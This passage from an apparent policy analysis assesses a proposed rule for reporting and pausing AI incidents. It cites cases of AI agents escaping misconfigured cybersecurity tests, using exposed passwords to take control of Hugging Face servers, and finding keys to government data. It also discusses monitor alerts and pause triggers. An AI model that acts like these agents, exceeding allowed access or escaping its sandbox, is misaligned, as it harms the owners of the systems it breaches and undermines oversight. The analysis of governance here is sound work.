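| Anthropic | Produced an independent measurement, but no restriction | Unknown |

Other incidents would have added false alarms. In one case Condon describes, OpenAI agents found keys to US Department of Education data but gathered only public information. A report of this so soon after the Hugging Face incident could have stopped a training run.

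The rule about two reports in 90 days might be met almost all the time. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes, about one in 47,000. At that rate, a billion runs would produce roughly 21,000 reports. The rate for ordinary work should be much lower, since the escapes came from misconfigured hacking tests, but a workable rule would still have to weigh reports by severity.

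The schedule is also too slow to stop a break-in under way. At Hugging Face, the agents went from finding exposed passwords to controlling groups of servers in about two days. OpenAI has since adopted its own faster rule. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law could require every frontier developer to have a trigger like this, with a pause as the default. Officials would then be responsible for warning victims, checking the repair and deciding whether the model could restart.

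### Why four events prove little

A rule that is right 80% of the time would get all four events right in 41% of cases (0.8⁴), while a coin toss would do so in 6%. Even a perfect score would therefore be modest evidence that a rule is reliable. The events are also not independent, since three of them happened at one company within about three months.

With two days to order tests instead of seven, the regulator would have done so by 10 July, a day before the break-in, but a deadline chosen in hindsight to fit one incident may be useless in the next. The sample also includes only events that became public. It leaves out undiscovered breaches and most of the harmless models that the schedule would have stopped, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

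Companies would also behave differently if the rule existed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old runs, and developers would have less reason to search if each discovery meant stopping a run. Employees might avoid writing down what they saw if doing so started a 72-hour deadline. But the late-May warning might have reached senior managers if the law had required a report. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September without a legal trigger, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Under such a law, it might have stopped earlier to avoid an order, or waited for the regulator to decide.

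Even the facts of a past event can be hard to establish. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts for their outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR (2026) reports that the data were incomplete and that the investigators had to rely on "often-unreliable AI agents" for much of the analysis.
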